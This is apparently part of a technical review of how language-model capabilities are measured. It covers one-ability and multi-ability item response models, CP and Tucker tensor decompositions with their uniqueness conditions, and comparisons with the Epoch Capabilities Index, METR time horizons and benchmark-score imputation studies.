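Sets of items give stronger evidence than pairs. Suppose a model passes 16 of 20 hard items but only 6 of 20 easy ones. If both sets depend on a single ability, the model's chance of success must be at least as high on the easy items as on the hard ones. Even if the two chances were equal, a gap this large would occur in only about one in a thousand models. Chance could therefore produce a few such models among thousands, but the same gap across a whole family of models would be good evidence that the family learns in a different order.

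Yao and colleagues present two kinds of evidence against a single order. First, they fitted a one-ability model without requiring discriminations to be positive. Many items had discriminations near zero or negative, which means that stronger language models did no better on them or did worse. The fitted model predicted a nearly unanimous result for 42.5% of the items, but the language models agreed on only 2.7%. Second, they compared pairs of language models on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA. In many pairs, the stronger model got a substantial fraction of the weaker model's right answers wrong.

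These results rule out a Guttman scale, but they are weaker evidence against a single ability combined with luck. If one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 70% chance, the stronger model will still miss 30% of the questions that the weaker one gets right. To rule this out, Yao and colleagues would need to compare their fractions with those a one-ability model predicts. The unanimous predictions may have a similar explanation. If every model has a 70% chance on an item, rounding each chance to "right" or "wrong" gives a unanimous prediction, even though the chances are accurate. Large numbers of negative discriminations are harder to explain by luck, but Hofmann and colleagues found that wrong answer labels can produce them.

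Their alternative represents each question and each language model as a vector, or list of numbers. The direction of a question's vector is meant to capture its topic, and the length its difficulty. The chance of a right answer depends on how far the language model's vector extends in the question's direction, minus the length of the question's vector. A neural network computes each question's vector from its wording, so the method can also predict whether a language model will answer a new question correctly. With 16 numbers per vector, these predictions were already more accurate than those of a rival method, which was right 74% of the time, and accuracy kept improving up to about 256 numbers. This is better evidence for several abilities than the fit to the test set. Some of the gain could still come from more accurate estimates of difficulty, since the same vector represents both topic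 and difficulty.

Yao and colleagues built an arithmetic direction from three sets of mathematics questions and found that it also picked out calculation questions in subjects such as virology and astronomy. But law questions also resembled mathematics and science questions, which they attribute to multi-step reasoning, and history and foreign policy questions aligned with biology questions, which they attribute to factual recall.

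Difficulty could explain both of these patterns. In Takayama and Shimizu's results, a model 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations below the average has an even chance of correctly answering a typical question in high school biology, American history or foreign policy. Law is harder, with an even chance at 0.2 below the average. Elementary, college and high school mathematics are harder still, at 0.4, 1.2 and 2.3 above it. Each subject's scale was fitted separately, so the comparison is rough. In the formula, a question's direction can also affect its difficulty. If the language models' vectors point mostly the same way, questions that point that way are easier for all of them. Yao and colleagues could check whether difficulty is the reason by comparing only questions with the same pass rate. If law questions still resembled mathematics questions more than history questions did, difficulty could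 not be the reason.

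## What do tensor decompositions add, and what must hold for them to work?

Factor analysis leaves the analyst to choose a rotation, because many sets of loadings imply the same correlations. Adding a third axis to the data can remove that choice. The analyst stacks several tables of results, for example one per training run, and looks for a single set of components that explains them all. This works only if the runs differ in a particular way, and language models often seem not to meet that condition.

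### One profile per axis

Let x_ijk be the score of training run i on item j at model size k. The runs could also be model families, and checkpoints could take the place of sizes. CP decomposition writes each score as a sum of R components:

x_ijk ≈ a_i1·b_j1·c_k1 + a_i2·b_j2·c_k2 + … + a_iR·b_jR·c_kR

For component r, the values b_jr show which items belong to it, and the values c_kr show how it grows with size, and therefore its entry scale. The multiplier a_ir measures how strongly the component appears in run i. Doubling every c_kr and halving every b_jr changes neither the scores nor the entry scale.

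The table below uses the two sub-abilities from the example of subtracting size, with entry scales of 10^21.5 and 10^22.5 operations, and adds a second run. Run 1 has a multiplier of 1 on both sub-abilities, while Run 2 has 0.5 on the first and 1 on the second.

| Training compute | Run 1, A items | Run 1, B items | Run 2, A items | Run 2, B items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
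| 10^21.5 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 10^22 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 10^22.5 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 10^23 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

With run 1 alone, the rotation problem remains, because an analyst could replace the two growth curves with their sum and their difference and still reproduce every score. The A items would be half the sum plus half the difference, and the B items half the sum minus half the difference. But CP allows only the multipliers to change between runs. In run 2, matching the A items requires a multiplier of 0.5 for both the sum and the difference, while matching the B items requires a multiplier of 1 for both. No choice of multipliers meets both requirements, so the second run rules out the rotated solution.

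If run 2 had a multiplier of 0.5 on both sub-abilities, the rotated solution would fit again. The runs therefore have to differ in the relative strength of their sub-abilities. A run that is weaker by the same factor on every sub-ability doesn't help rule out the rotated solution.

The Tucker decomposition is more flexible. It combines every profile on one axis with every profile on the others:

x_ijk ≈ sum over p, q and r of g_pqr·a_ip·b_jq·c_kr

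The numbers g_pqr measure how much of each combination the data contain, and together they form a small table called the core. The axes can have different numbers of profiles, so ten groups of items could share three growth curves. CP is the special case in which the core is zero except where p = q = r. The extra flexibility brings back the rotation problem, because an analyst can mix the profiles on any axis and undo the mixing in the core without changing any predicted score. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) explain this in their survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* and conclude that Tucker factors are not directly interpretable, while CP factors often are.

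### Kruskal's condition

The standard guarantee that a CP solution is unique comes from the mathematician Joseph Kruskal. It uses the k-rank of each axis, which is the largest number k such that any k of the profiles on that axis are linearly independent. Profiles are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If R components reproduce a three-axis table exactly, they are unique, apart from their order and units, whenever

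k-rank of runs + k-rank of items + k-rank of sizes ≥ 2R + 2

With three components, the right-hand side is 8. If the three profiles on each axis are linearly independent, the k-ranks are 3, 3 and 3, and their sum of 9 meets the condition. If two of the components grow in proportion along the size axis, their size profiles are linearly dependent, so the k-rank of sizes falls to 1 and the sum to 7. Tarasov and colleagues note that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the solution can be unique even when the condition fails. In this case the solution is ambiguous, because the two components share one growth curve and only their run and item profiles can distinguish them. Separating them is an ordinary two-axis factor analysis, with the usual freedom to rotate. Using a tensor therefore makes it no easier to separate two sub-abilities that have the same entry scale and the same shape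 of curve.

The run axis is likely to cause more trouble. If all runs learn the same skills at the same sizes, they all have the same multipliers, and the k-rank of that axis is 1 however many runs there are. *Exploring dynamic metabolomics data with multiway data analysis* describes a similar case in simulated cell chemistry, where the researchers deliberately varied a single enzyme. The subject axis had too few independent profiles for a two-component CP model. They instead used Paralind, a variant with one profile for the subjects and two for each other axis, which explained 96% of the data.

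Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Two S-shaped curves in the table whose entry scales are half a factor of ten apart have a cosine similarity of 0.95 (1 means exactly proportional) over these five sizes. They count as independent, but a little noise could make them very hard to tell apart.

### Right-or-wrong scores

Like the common factor model, CP can predict success rates below 0 or above 1 for right-or-wrong items. The usual remedy is to use a link function, so that the decomposition applies to the log-odds of success instead of the success rate. This also changes what the decomposition requires, because each logistic growth curve becomes a straight line in log compute, s·(x − t), which crosses zero at the entry scale t if there is no guessing. A multiplier now makes a run's curve steeper or shallower around the same entry scale, instead of raising or lowering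 its plateau.

Every straight line is a weighted sum of a constant and x, so the k-rank of the size axis can't exceed 2, however many sizes the researchers test. For five components, the condition requires the three k-ranks to total at least 12, so the run and item axes must each have a k-rank of 5, which requires at least five runs with suitably different multipliers. On raw success rates, five curves could be linearly independent over five sizes, so two runs would be enough in principle.

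A second complication arises even if there is only one ability. Suppose the log-odds are u_i + v_j + w_k, where u_i is how efficiently a run turns compute into ability, v_j is how easy the item is, and w_k is the gain from size. This is a Rasch model whose ability depends on the run and the size. Two components can come very close to reproducing it:

100·(1 + u_i/100)·(1 + v_j/100)·(1 + w_k/100) − 100

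If u_i, v_j and w_k are all 1, this gives 3.03 instead of 3. Replacing 100 with 10,000 gives 3.0003. The approximation keeps improving as the two components grow larger and cancel each other more exactly, so there is no best two-component fit. This is called degeneracy. According to Tarasov and colleagues, the tensors without a best fit are not isolated exceptions, so adding a little noise to the data doesn't reliably remove the problem. The metabolomics simulations also produced degenerate CP models for some reaction rates.

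A sensible precaution is to fit the terms u_i, v_j and w_k separately and decompose only the residual. If the items measured a single ability and discriminated equally, there would be no residual. Items that discriminate differently would leave a pattern in the residual even with a single ability, so this precaution doesn't fully separate sub-abilities from other properties of the items.

### Families that arrive late

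CP's most doubtful assumption, at least for language models, is that growth curves differ between runs only by a multiplier. Model families differ in how much compute they need to reach a given level, so one family may follow the same curve as another but at higher compute. Multiplying a curve that rises at 10^21.5 operations by a constant cannot produce one that rises at 10^22.5.

Suppose all the items test one sub-ability, for which three families have entry scales of 10^21.5, 10^22 and 10^22.5. Reproducing their success rates at the five scales in the table takes three components. The first accounts for 95.3% of the sum of squared scores, the second for 4.4% and the third for 0.3%. The second component is negative at 10^22 and positive at 10^23, and its multiplier is highest for the slowest family. An analyst might easily mistake it for a late-emerging sub-ability at which the slowest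 family excels.

All three components in this example have the same item profile, which is a useful warning sign. *On Large-Scale Dynamic Topic Modeling with Nonnegative CP Tensor Decomposition* (2020) reports a similar sign in artificial data where two topics switched positions halfway through. The decomposition returned four components, in two nearly identical pairs. This sign is less reliable if items also differ in difficulty, because a delay then affects easy and hard items at different model sizes, so the extra components have different item profiles.

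Changes in the ranking of runs also hint that one multiplier per run is not enough. With a single component and positive multipliers, the runs would keep the same order at every size. *TokEval* (2026) compares 18 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, by training a model with each at four sizes from about 222 million to 1.27 billion parameters. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of the models' prediction errors between neighbouring sizes was 0.88, 0.92 and 0.75. Noise, a second component or different timing could each explain why these values are below 1.

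### Aligning the curves

The simplest remedy is to shift each family's curve before the decomposition. For example, researchers could compare families at equal average loss instead of equal compute. This works if every sub-ability in a slow family is late by the same amount. If the family is late in mathematics but early in reading, no single shift will align both.

The same problem occurs in chromatography, which separates the chemicals in a mixture, because a substance can emerge at slightly different times in different runs. *Flexible Implementation of the Trilinearity Constraint in Multivariate Curve Resolution* found that correcting these shifts during the fit gave better results than imposing the strict three-axis model. When the shapes of the curves also changed, the paper recommended a two-axis analysis of the stacked tables, which gives up the extra constraint that removes rotation.

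Shifted CP models estimate the delays together with the factors. The version in *Constrained CPD of Complex-Valued Multi-Subject fMRI Data*, a study of brain scans, replaces c_kr with c_r(k − τ_ir), where τ_ir is the delay of component r in subject i. Each component can therefore have its own delay in each subject, or in each training run. This version shifts curves circularly, so values that leave one end of the scan return at the other. Circular shifts would make no sense for scaling curves, because the high scores of the largest models would reappear among the smallest. The fit would instead have to extend the size axis beyond the measured range.

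*Order-preserving factor analysis (OPFA)* (Tibau Puig and Hero, 2011) studied how gene activity changes after people are infected with a virus. The same groups of genes switched on in different people, but at different times. OPFA lets each factor have its own delay but requires the factors to start in the same order in everyone. This shared order resembles the implicit curriculum hypothesis for language models. The flexibility has a drawback, since Tibau Puig and Hero list CP, but not OPFA, as having a unique solution.

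PARAFAC2 lets every run have its own growth curves, but the cosine similarity between any two components' curves must be the same in all runs. Erdős, Chatzis and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting host-specific developmental signatures from longitudinal microbiome data*, compared it with CP on gut bacteria, which can mature in the same way but at different paces in different infants. In a simulation with 36 microbes, 21 time points and 12 subjects, one of the three components was delayed by a different amount in each of several subjects. PARAFAC2 recovered these individual curves better than CP did.

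S-shaped scaling curves only approximately meet the PARAFAC2 requirement. In the earlier table, the A and B curves have a cosine similarity of 0.84. If a family reaches both half an order of magnitude later, the similarity is 0.83, which is close enough to be harmless. If it reaches both a full order of magnitude later, the similarity rises to 0.93 because its B curve has barely begun to rise at these scales.

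The pattern of delays can help distinguish sub-abilities from differences in difficulty. If one ability grows linearly with log compute, an item of difficulty z has a log-compute threshold of (z − b)/a, where a and b depend on the family. Plotting one family's log-compute thresholds against another's must give a straight line, even if the second family starts later and improves more slowly. Suppose three groups of items have thresholds at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 in the first family. Thresholds of 10^21.5, 10^23 and 10^24.5 in the second would be consistent with one ability, since every gap is 1.5 times as wide on the log scale. Thresholds of 10^21.5, 10^22 and 10^24 would be inconsistent with one ability, even though the groups are in the same order. The test works only if ability grows linearly with log compute in both families, or at least follows curves of the same shape.

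### What researchers have factored so far

The CP model in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* is the closest in form, but its third axis is raters instead of scale. The other two axes are generative models and prompts. One rater is human, and the others are automated judges, which are language models that score answers. The CP model uses ten components and an ordered logistic link, because the ratings are graded instead of right or wrong.

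The researchers first used the automated ratings to estimate the profiles of the generative models and prompts. They then held those profiles fixed and used the scarce human ratings to estimate only the human rater's ten multipliers and the cut-offs between ratings. On three collections of ratings, this method predicted held-out human judgments better than simpler alternatives. With only 10% of the human ratings, it also detected differences between models within categories of prompts. For example, the image generator Imagen matched a rival on prompts with complex language but did worse on another category.

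In a comparison of two language models, Llama 3.3 70B was significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 8% of prompts, and on another 24% the interval for the difference included zero. The researchers count the 24% as ties and conclude that Llama could replace Gemini on about 32% of prompts with no loss. This conclusion is too strong, because an interval that includes zero may only mean the data are too sparse to show a difference.

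They also didn't try to interpret the ten components as skills. They proved that the components would be unique under Kruskal's condition and several others, but didn't impose these conditions when fitting because their goal was prediction. One of the collections, BigGen Bench, has 695 prompts, 15 automated judges and only four language models. The k-rank of the model axis is therefore at most 4, and the three k-ranks sum to at most 4 + 10 + 10 = 24, barely above the 22 that ten components need. The condition can still be met, even though an ordinary factor analysis of four models could not support ten factors.

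*LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* uses the Tucker form to analyze votes in which users compare two models' answers. It aims to estimate scores, with valid margins of error, for combinations of model and context that have few votes. The theory allows any number of axes, such as task category, language and user group, but the experiments use only two-axis tables. In a simulation with 200 models, 200 categories and 60,000 votes, a five-factor fit had a relative error of 0.41, compared with 4.01 for separate estimates in each category.

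The real data were 81,150 votes from Arena, a public site for comparing language models, arranged as 30 models by 10 task categories. Three factors accounted for about 95% of the sum of squared scores. This supports treating the table as low-rank, but it is weak evidence of how many skills there are, because the scores were centred within each category, so differences in overall strength between models remain in the table and could account for much of the 95%. With a fifth of the votes, the low-rank method estimated Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score with a standard error of 0.16, compared with 0.27 for separate estimates.

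An earlier paper, *Towards More Fine-grained and Reliable NLP Performance Prediction* (2021), applied CP to tables with four axes, again to fill in missing results. For the task of finding names in text, the axes were the model, the dataset, an attribute of the text, and a bucket of examples with similar values of that attribute.

No published study appears to have decomposed a table of items by training runs by scales. The survey by Tarasov and colleagues sorts tensor methods for language models into seven stages, from tokenization to interpretability, none of which is evaluation. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* takes a related approach, estimating four latent abilities from benchmark scores. Mathematical skill was strongly associated with the amount of training data, while common-sense reasoning was more closely linked to model size. A single scale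 axis that combines training data and model size could therefore hide a difference between sub-abilities.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a few growth curves might be enough. Liu and colleagues used the accuracy curves of other tasks to predict how accuracy on each of 26 composite tasks changed during training. They gave more weight to tasks with similar function vectors, which summarize a model's internal activity while it performs a task. The predictions explained 67% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. A low-rank table would produce this predictability, though tasks of similar difficulty may also have similar curves.

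### A design with public checkpoints

Existing models would allow a first attempt. Baherwani and colleagues used Pythia models of five sizes with ten random seeds each. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists 27 Pythia checkpoints, from the start of training to step 143,000. Taking a similar set of checkpoints from every run would give 10 × 5 × 27 = 1,350 models. Testing each on 1,000 items would fill a four-axis table with 1.35 million scores. Because size and training time would be on separate axes, the analysis could separate the effects of parameters and data.

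In this fully crossed design, every seed answers every item at every size and checkpoint. The largest model has only 410 million parameters, so the items would have to be simple, such as changing letter case or continuing a repeated sequence. Seeds differ mainly in when they learn a skill, so the researchers should compare CP with a shifted model from the start. Since all the runs use the same training data, they may not differ enough in the relative strength of their skills.

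Different model families would supply more variation, but their checkpoints are harder to align. The same list has checkpoints of OLMo2-7B up to step 928,646, and of OLMo3 up to step 1,413,814 in the first of three training stages, each with its own step count. A step can involve different amounts of text in different families, so to get a common axis, researchers would have to convert steps to tokens or compute, and then interpolate between checkpoints. Having only three or four families would also limit how many components the data could identify, especially with a link function. The best design would be to train a new set of small models on different data mixtures, for example with added code or mathematics, and to train every mixture at every size. *TokEval* did this with tokenizers instead of data mixtures, which shows that the design is practical at modest sizes.

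CP can work with some gaps in the table. In the simulations in *Scalable Tensor Factorizations for Incomplete Data* (2010), it recovered five components even when up to 95% of the entries were missing. In the largest table, which was 150 by 120 by 90, the remaining 5% is 81,000 entries, far more than the model's 1,796 free parameters. Gaps in public results are a bigger problem because they tend to affect the same part of the table. For example, if a family has no large models, its results contain no direct evidence about its late skills.

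Failed or empty answers can produce misleading components. *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* (2026) re-examined a Tucker decomposition of what vision-language models wrote about 360 images in seven contexts. One factor had seemed to represent cooking, but about two thirds of the responses in the chef context were blank, and the decomposition had treated them all as identical text. In a table of benchmark scores, a similar component could appear if researchers marked answers in an unreadable format as wrong.

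To choose the number of components, the researchers could adapt a rule from Erdős and colleagues, leaving out training runs where the original leaves out subjects. Erdős and colleagues repeatedly leave out some of the subjects, refit the model and match the components from each pair of fits. For CP, the similarity of two matched components is the product of their profiles' cosine similarities on the two axes that the fits share, so components with a cosine similarity of 0.95 on each axis score about 0.90. The rule selects the largest number of components for which at least 90% of the average similarity scores exceed 0.9.

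The rule protects against components that come from a few unusual runs, but not against artefacts that affect every run. For example, blank answers or differences in timing between families can produce a stable component. The researchers should therefore also simulate data from a single ability, using the item difficulties and family delays estimated from the real data, and apply the same decomposition. If the simulated table yields as many stable components as the real one, the decomposition is not evidence of separate sub-abilities.

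## How do decompositions compare with single capability curves?

Most people who follow AI progress use a single number for each model, which is simpler than a factor or tensor decomposition. The two best-known examples are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Both come from logistic curves with one ability per model, so they are the one-factor case of the methods described so far. Whether several abilities work better than one depends on the aim, which may be to fill in missing scores, forecast stronger models or explain a model's strengths and weaknesses.

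### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the formula behind the index, which has the same form as the two-parameter IRT model but treats each benchmark as a single item. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The slope of a single capability curve depends on how much the benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, scores rise steeply once models can solve tasks of that difficulty.

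A program fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The original version covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but used only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of those possible. Missing scores matter less than in ordinary factor analysis, because results from models tested on two benchmarks show which is harder, so models tested on only one of them can be placed on the same scale. Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks this way.

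In log-odds, this is a one-factor model in which the slope is the benchmark's loading. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that one number can't fully describe a model, but justifies using one as the simplest assumption to try first.

The formula doesn't fix the units. For example, adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predictions, so Epoch AI sets two reference points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, reports that the index uses each model's best score on a benchmark across settings such as the amount of thinking allowed. A model's value can therefore combine scores from different settings that no single setting would produce together.

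Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts a model's capability index into an expected score. For example, on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1 per point, a model with an index of 130 should score 12%, one at 166 should score 83%, and one at 174 should score 92%.

*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports the highest value so far, 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Small gaps like these mean little without error margins. For example, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a value of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a method with better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between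 models.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures difficulty in a different way, by how long a task takes a human expert. For each AI model, it fits a logistic curve to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the expert needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 20% of sixteen-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks, so its horizon at 80% reliability is one hour.

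The curve needs tasks that a model often fails. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, the halfway point lies beyond the data, and its estimate depends heavily on a few results. In May 2026, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Adding harder benchmarks can extend the ECI's range, but when few models do well on a new benchmark, most of the scores lie on the flat lower part of its curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the benchmark's estimated difficulty is then probably too high.

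The two measures agree well. Capability on the original ECI scale predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. Capability at the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to the time horizon doubling about every four months. However, the comparison covers models from different years, which inflates the agreement between almost any two tests. The agreement is therefore good evidence that both measures track general progress, but it does little to rule out other factors.

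### Predicting missing scores

If one number described a model completely, it would predict the model's missing scores as well as any larger set of numbers could. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested this on a table of public scores for 84 models and 133 benchmarks, in which only 2,604 of the 11,172 cells were filled. They hid some of the known scores and predicted them with Soft-Impute. This method fills the gaps with guesses, approximates the whole table using a fixed number of dimensions, replaces the guesses with the approximated values, and repeats until the values settle.

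The error was lowest with two dimensions, for both raw scores and log-odds. With log-odds, the one-dimensional version is almost the same as the ECI formula, since each benchmark has its own average and its own slope. Its higher error is therefore close to direct evidence that two dimensions fit better than the ECI.

The second dimension helps less clearly with new models. In a stricter test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos set aside the newest 17 models and predicted the rest of each one's scores from two thirds of them and the older models' scores. Two dimensions were still best with log-odds, but with raw scores the errors for one, two and three dimensions were similar, with overlapping intervals. The best number of dimensions also varied with the method. Non-negative factorization, which doesn't allow negative loadings, usually did best with one, while probabilistic factorization did best with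 three or five.

They also looked at parts of the table with no missing scores, where two components always explained more than 90% of the variance. These parts were small, though. The one with the most benchmarks had 13, but only six models.

All 133 benchmarks load on the first dimension with the same sign, so it resembles a general factor. Zeng and Papailiopoulos interpret the second dimension as a difference between domains, with coding and long documents at one end and web research and competition mathematics at the other. They note that this second dimension doesn't rank models by strength.

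But the models at its two ends suggest another explanation, differences in difficulty, which would produce a horseshoe pattern with middling models at one end and both weak and strong models at the other. The five highest are middling by 2026 standards, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Four of the five lowest are small, weak models, and the fifth is GPT-5.4, one of the five strongest on the first dimension. The benchmarks partly fit this explanation too. One end includes MBPP+, a set of short programming problems, and the other includes two mathematics competitions from 2026. Difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation, since using log-odds should remove much of the curvature and two dimensions still did best with them. Four of the five highest models are also versions of Claude, so the dimension may partly reflect one developer's priorities, like Epoch AI's second component.

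The final predictor, BenchPress, gives each model an overall offset and then adds a two-dimensional correction, so it describes each model with three numbers. Its median error on hidden scores was 4.6 points. When two models' real scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, it ranked them correctly 92% of the time.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted the scores of 27 models, using only models released earlier and a few of each new model's own scores. The median error fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the error because they count each known score as a prediction with zero error. For a model with 25 scores, ten of them known, the median of all 25 errors is only the third smallest of the errors on the 15 unknown scores.

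For comparison, they asked GPT-5.5 to predict the same hidden scores from five similar models. Without model and benchmark names, its median error was 4.7 points, about the same as BenchPress's. With the names, it fell to 3.5 points. Knowing what a benchmark tests, or remembering published results, helped more than any of the low-dimensional methods they tried.

A second dimension improves predictions, as Zhu's three factors did, but part of the improvement may come from differences in difficulty rather than a second skill.

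### Forecasting stronger models

Filling in a table mostly means predicting scores for models that resemble others already in it, whereas forecasting a larger model requires extrapolation. Observational scaling laws are the usual starting point for extrapolating with several abilities. Ruan and colleagues collected results for nearly 100 public models. Their main analysis covers 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families, each a series of models of different sizes with a similar training recipe.

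Their method has two steps. The first relates compute to capabilities, and the second relates capabilities to success on a task:

S = θ·log(compute) + ν

log-odds of success = β·S + α

Ruan and colleagues calculate S, a list of three capabilities, as principal components of ordinary benchmark scores. The values of θ and ν depend on the model family, while β and α depend on the task. Two models with the same S should therefore do equally well on a task, whatever family they come from. Ruan and colleagues conclude that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capabilities.

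θ contains a separate efficiency for each capability, so which model family is more efficient can depend on the task. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute raises general capability by 1.0 and programming by 0.1 in one family, and by 0.7 and 0.4 in a family trained on code. On a task that gives general capability a weight of 2 and programming a weight of 0, the log-odds of success rise by 2.0 in the first family and 1.4 in the second. If the weight on programming is 5 and the weight on general capability is still 2, they rise by 2.5 and 3.4. A single number per family would be enough only if the families' efficiencies differed by the same factor for every capability.

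The evidence for the first step is strong. Within each family, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. To test the second step, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, and predicted the scores of the other 30. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, predictions for the stronger models were much more accurate when based on capabilities than on compute, often with curves fitted to models that scored only slightly above chance. For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues had to lower the cutoff to a quarter of this compute because too many of the weaker models already did well on them.

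They also published predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models. The predictions held up, even for Llama 3.1 405B, which was among the most capable open models at the time. This is better evidence than most studies of factors offer, because nobody could adjust the curves after seeing the results. In another test, they used results from much weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, taking a series of actions instead of answering one question. A programming test had the most weight in these predictions. With a single index, they could have predicted that GPT-4 would do well, but not that programming skill mattered most.

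Three components gave the best predictions in most of their experiments, which favours several capabilities over one. However, they chose three partly because of those results, so the advantage may be a little smaller in a new test. Kearns found that scores on other subtasks predicted the performance of stronger models far better than parameter count did, but that result doesn't show whether several abilities predict better than one.

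Later work has narrowed the claim. Zeng and Papailiopoulos applied the method of Ruan and colleagues to their own table. When they used the eight benchmarks with the most scores to measure capabilities, the median error was 5.9 points, compared with 4.6 for their own method, BenchPress. When they filled in the whole table first, the error was 12.2 points. The method of Ruan and colleagues needs a set of benchmarks with scores for nearly every model, and public results for recent models rarely include one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos concede that it is better suited than BenchPress to predicting a model stronger than any in the data.

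They also found that a forecast's accuracy depends on which models it is based on. They trained BenchPress on either the oldest third or the middle third of their models, then gave it three scores for each model in the newest third and had it predict the rest. Training on the middle third gave more accurate predictions. This may be because the relations between benchmarks change as training methods change, but older models also have fewer scores on recent benchmarks, which could explain the difference.

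The ECI makes forecasting much simpler. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without such training have gained 6 points a year. An extrapolation from earlier models would have missed this change. A scaling law based on compute would also have missed it if the new training made compute more productive. Bogaart and colleagues point out that Claude Fable 5.2 is again above the trend set by earlier reasoning models.

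A good forecast of the index may also be a poor forecast of practical usefulness. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that METR's curve, and extrapolations of it based on the ECI, greatly overestimate the length of tasks AI models can complete in real research. It cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations implied. One possible reason is that real work needs skills that automatically graded tasks don't test. If so, extracting more dimensions from the same benchmark scores wouldn't solve the problem.

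### Explaining the exceptions

The prediction errors of a single curve can still help explain performance. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models tended to do better than the index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The paper suggests this is because developers prioritise different skills, though it calls the evidence weak.

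Epoch AI now calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 in software engineering, so a company choosing a model to write software would probably prefer it, even though Astra is two points ahead on the overall index. Separate indices avoid the problem of rotation because people choose the groups of benchmarks in advance, but for the same reason they can't reveal a grouping that nobody expected.

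Researchers have also built a version of the index with four abilities, because a single ability can't explain why people outrank many AI models on some tests and rank below them on others. Most people solve nearly all the abstract visual puzzles in tests such as ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. The researchers added nine groups of human test-takers to the table, from average people to committees of experts, and fitted a multidimensional IRT model. They named its four axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering.

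On these axes, the best models are already ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge but behind human experts on abstract puzzles. This is more informative than a single index of 166. The comparison also makes good use of test-takers who learned things in a different order, because that difference makes it possible to separate skills from difficulty.

But the scores alone didn't determine the four axes. The table was only 6% full, and the average test-taker had about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. At first, repeated runs of the program gave different sets of axes. The researchers then required experts to be at least as good as less skilled people on every axis, which still left two different solutions. The runs agreed on the axes only after the researchers also assumed that each new release in a model series tends to improve on the previous one. Even then, four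 of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, which made a difference of months or years to some forecasts of when AI would overtake people.

The fourth axis may not represent a skill. The benchmarks that define it most clearly are old and nearly saturated, and nobody had run them on models released after mid-2024, so the axis could reflect when people used a test as much as what the test measures.

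The version with four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than the version with one. Much of that gain could come from the human groups, which a single ability fits badly, so the result doesn't show that four abilities are needed to describe AI models alone. The same comparison without the human groups would be more informative.

An analyst tried to explain why AI models do better or worse on some tasks than METR's curves predict. The analyst asked GPT-5.4 to rate METR's tasks on about 25 mostly yes-or-no properties, such as whether a task resembles common training data, whether an AI agent can easily check its score, and whether the task needs new ideas. For each task, the analyst then averaged the differences between four recent models' actual success rates and the rates the curves predicted. Almost none of the properties explained these differences. The three that had seemed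 most promising had small effects with wide uncertainty, and one effect was opposite to the expected direction. Whether known approaches were enough to solve the task was barely significant on one of three measures.

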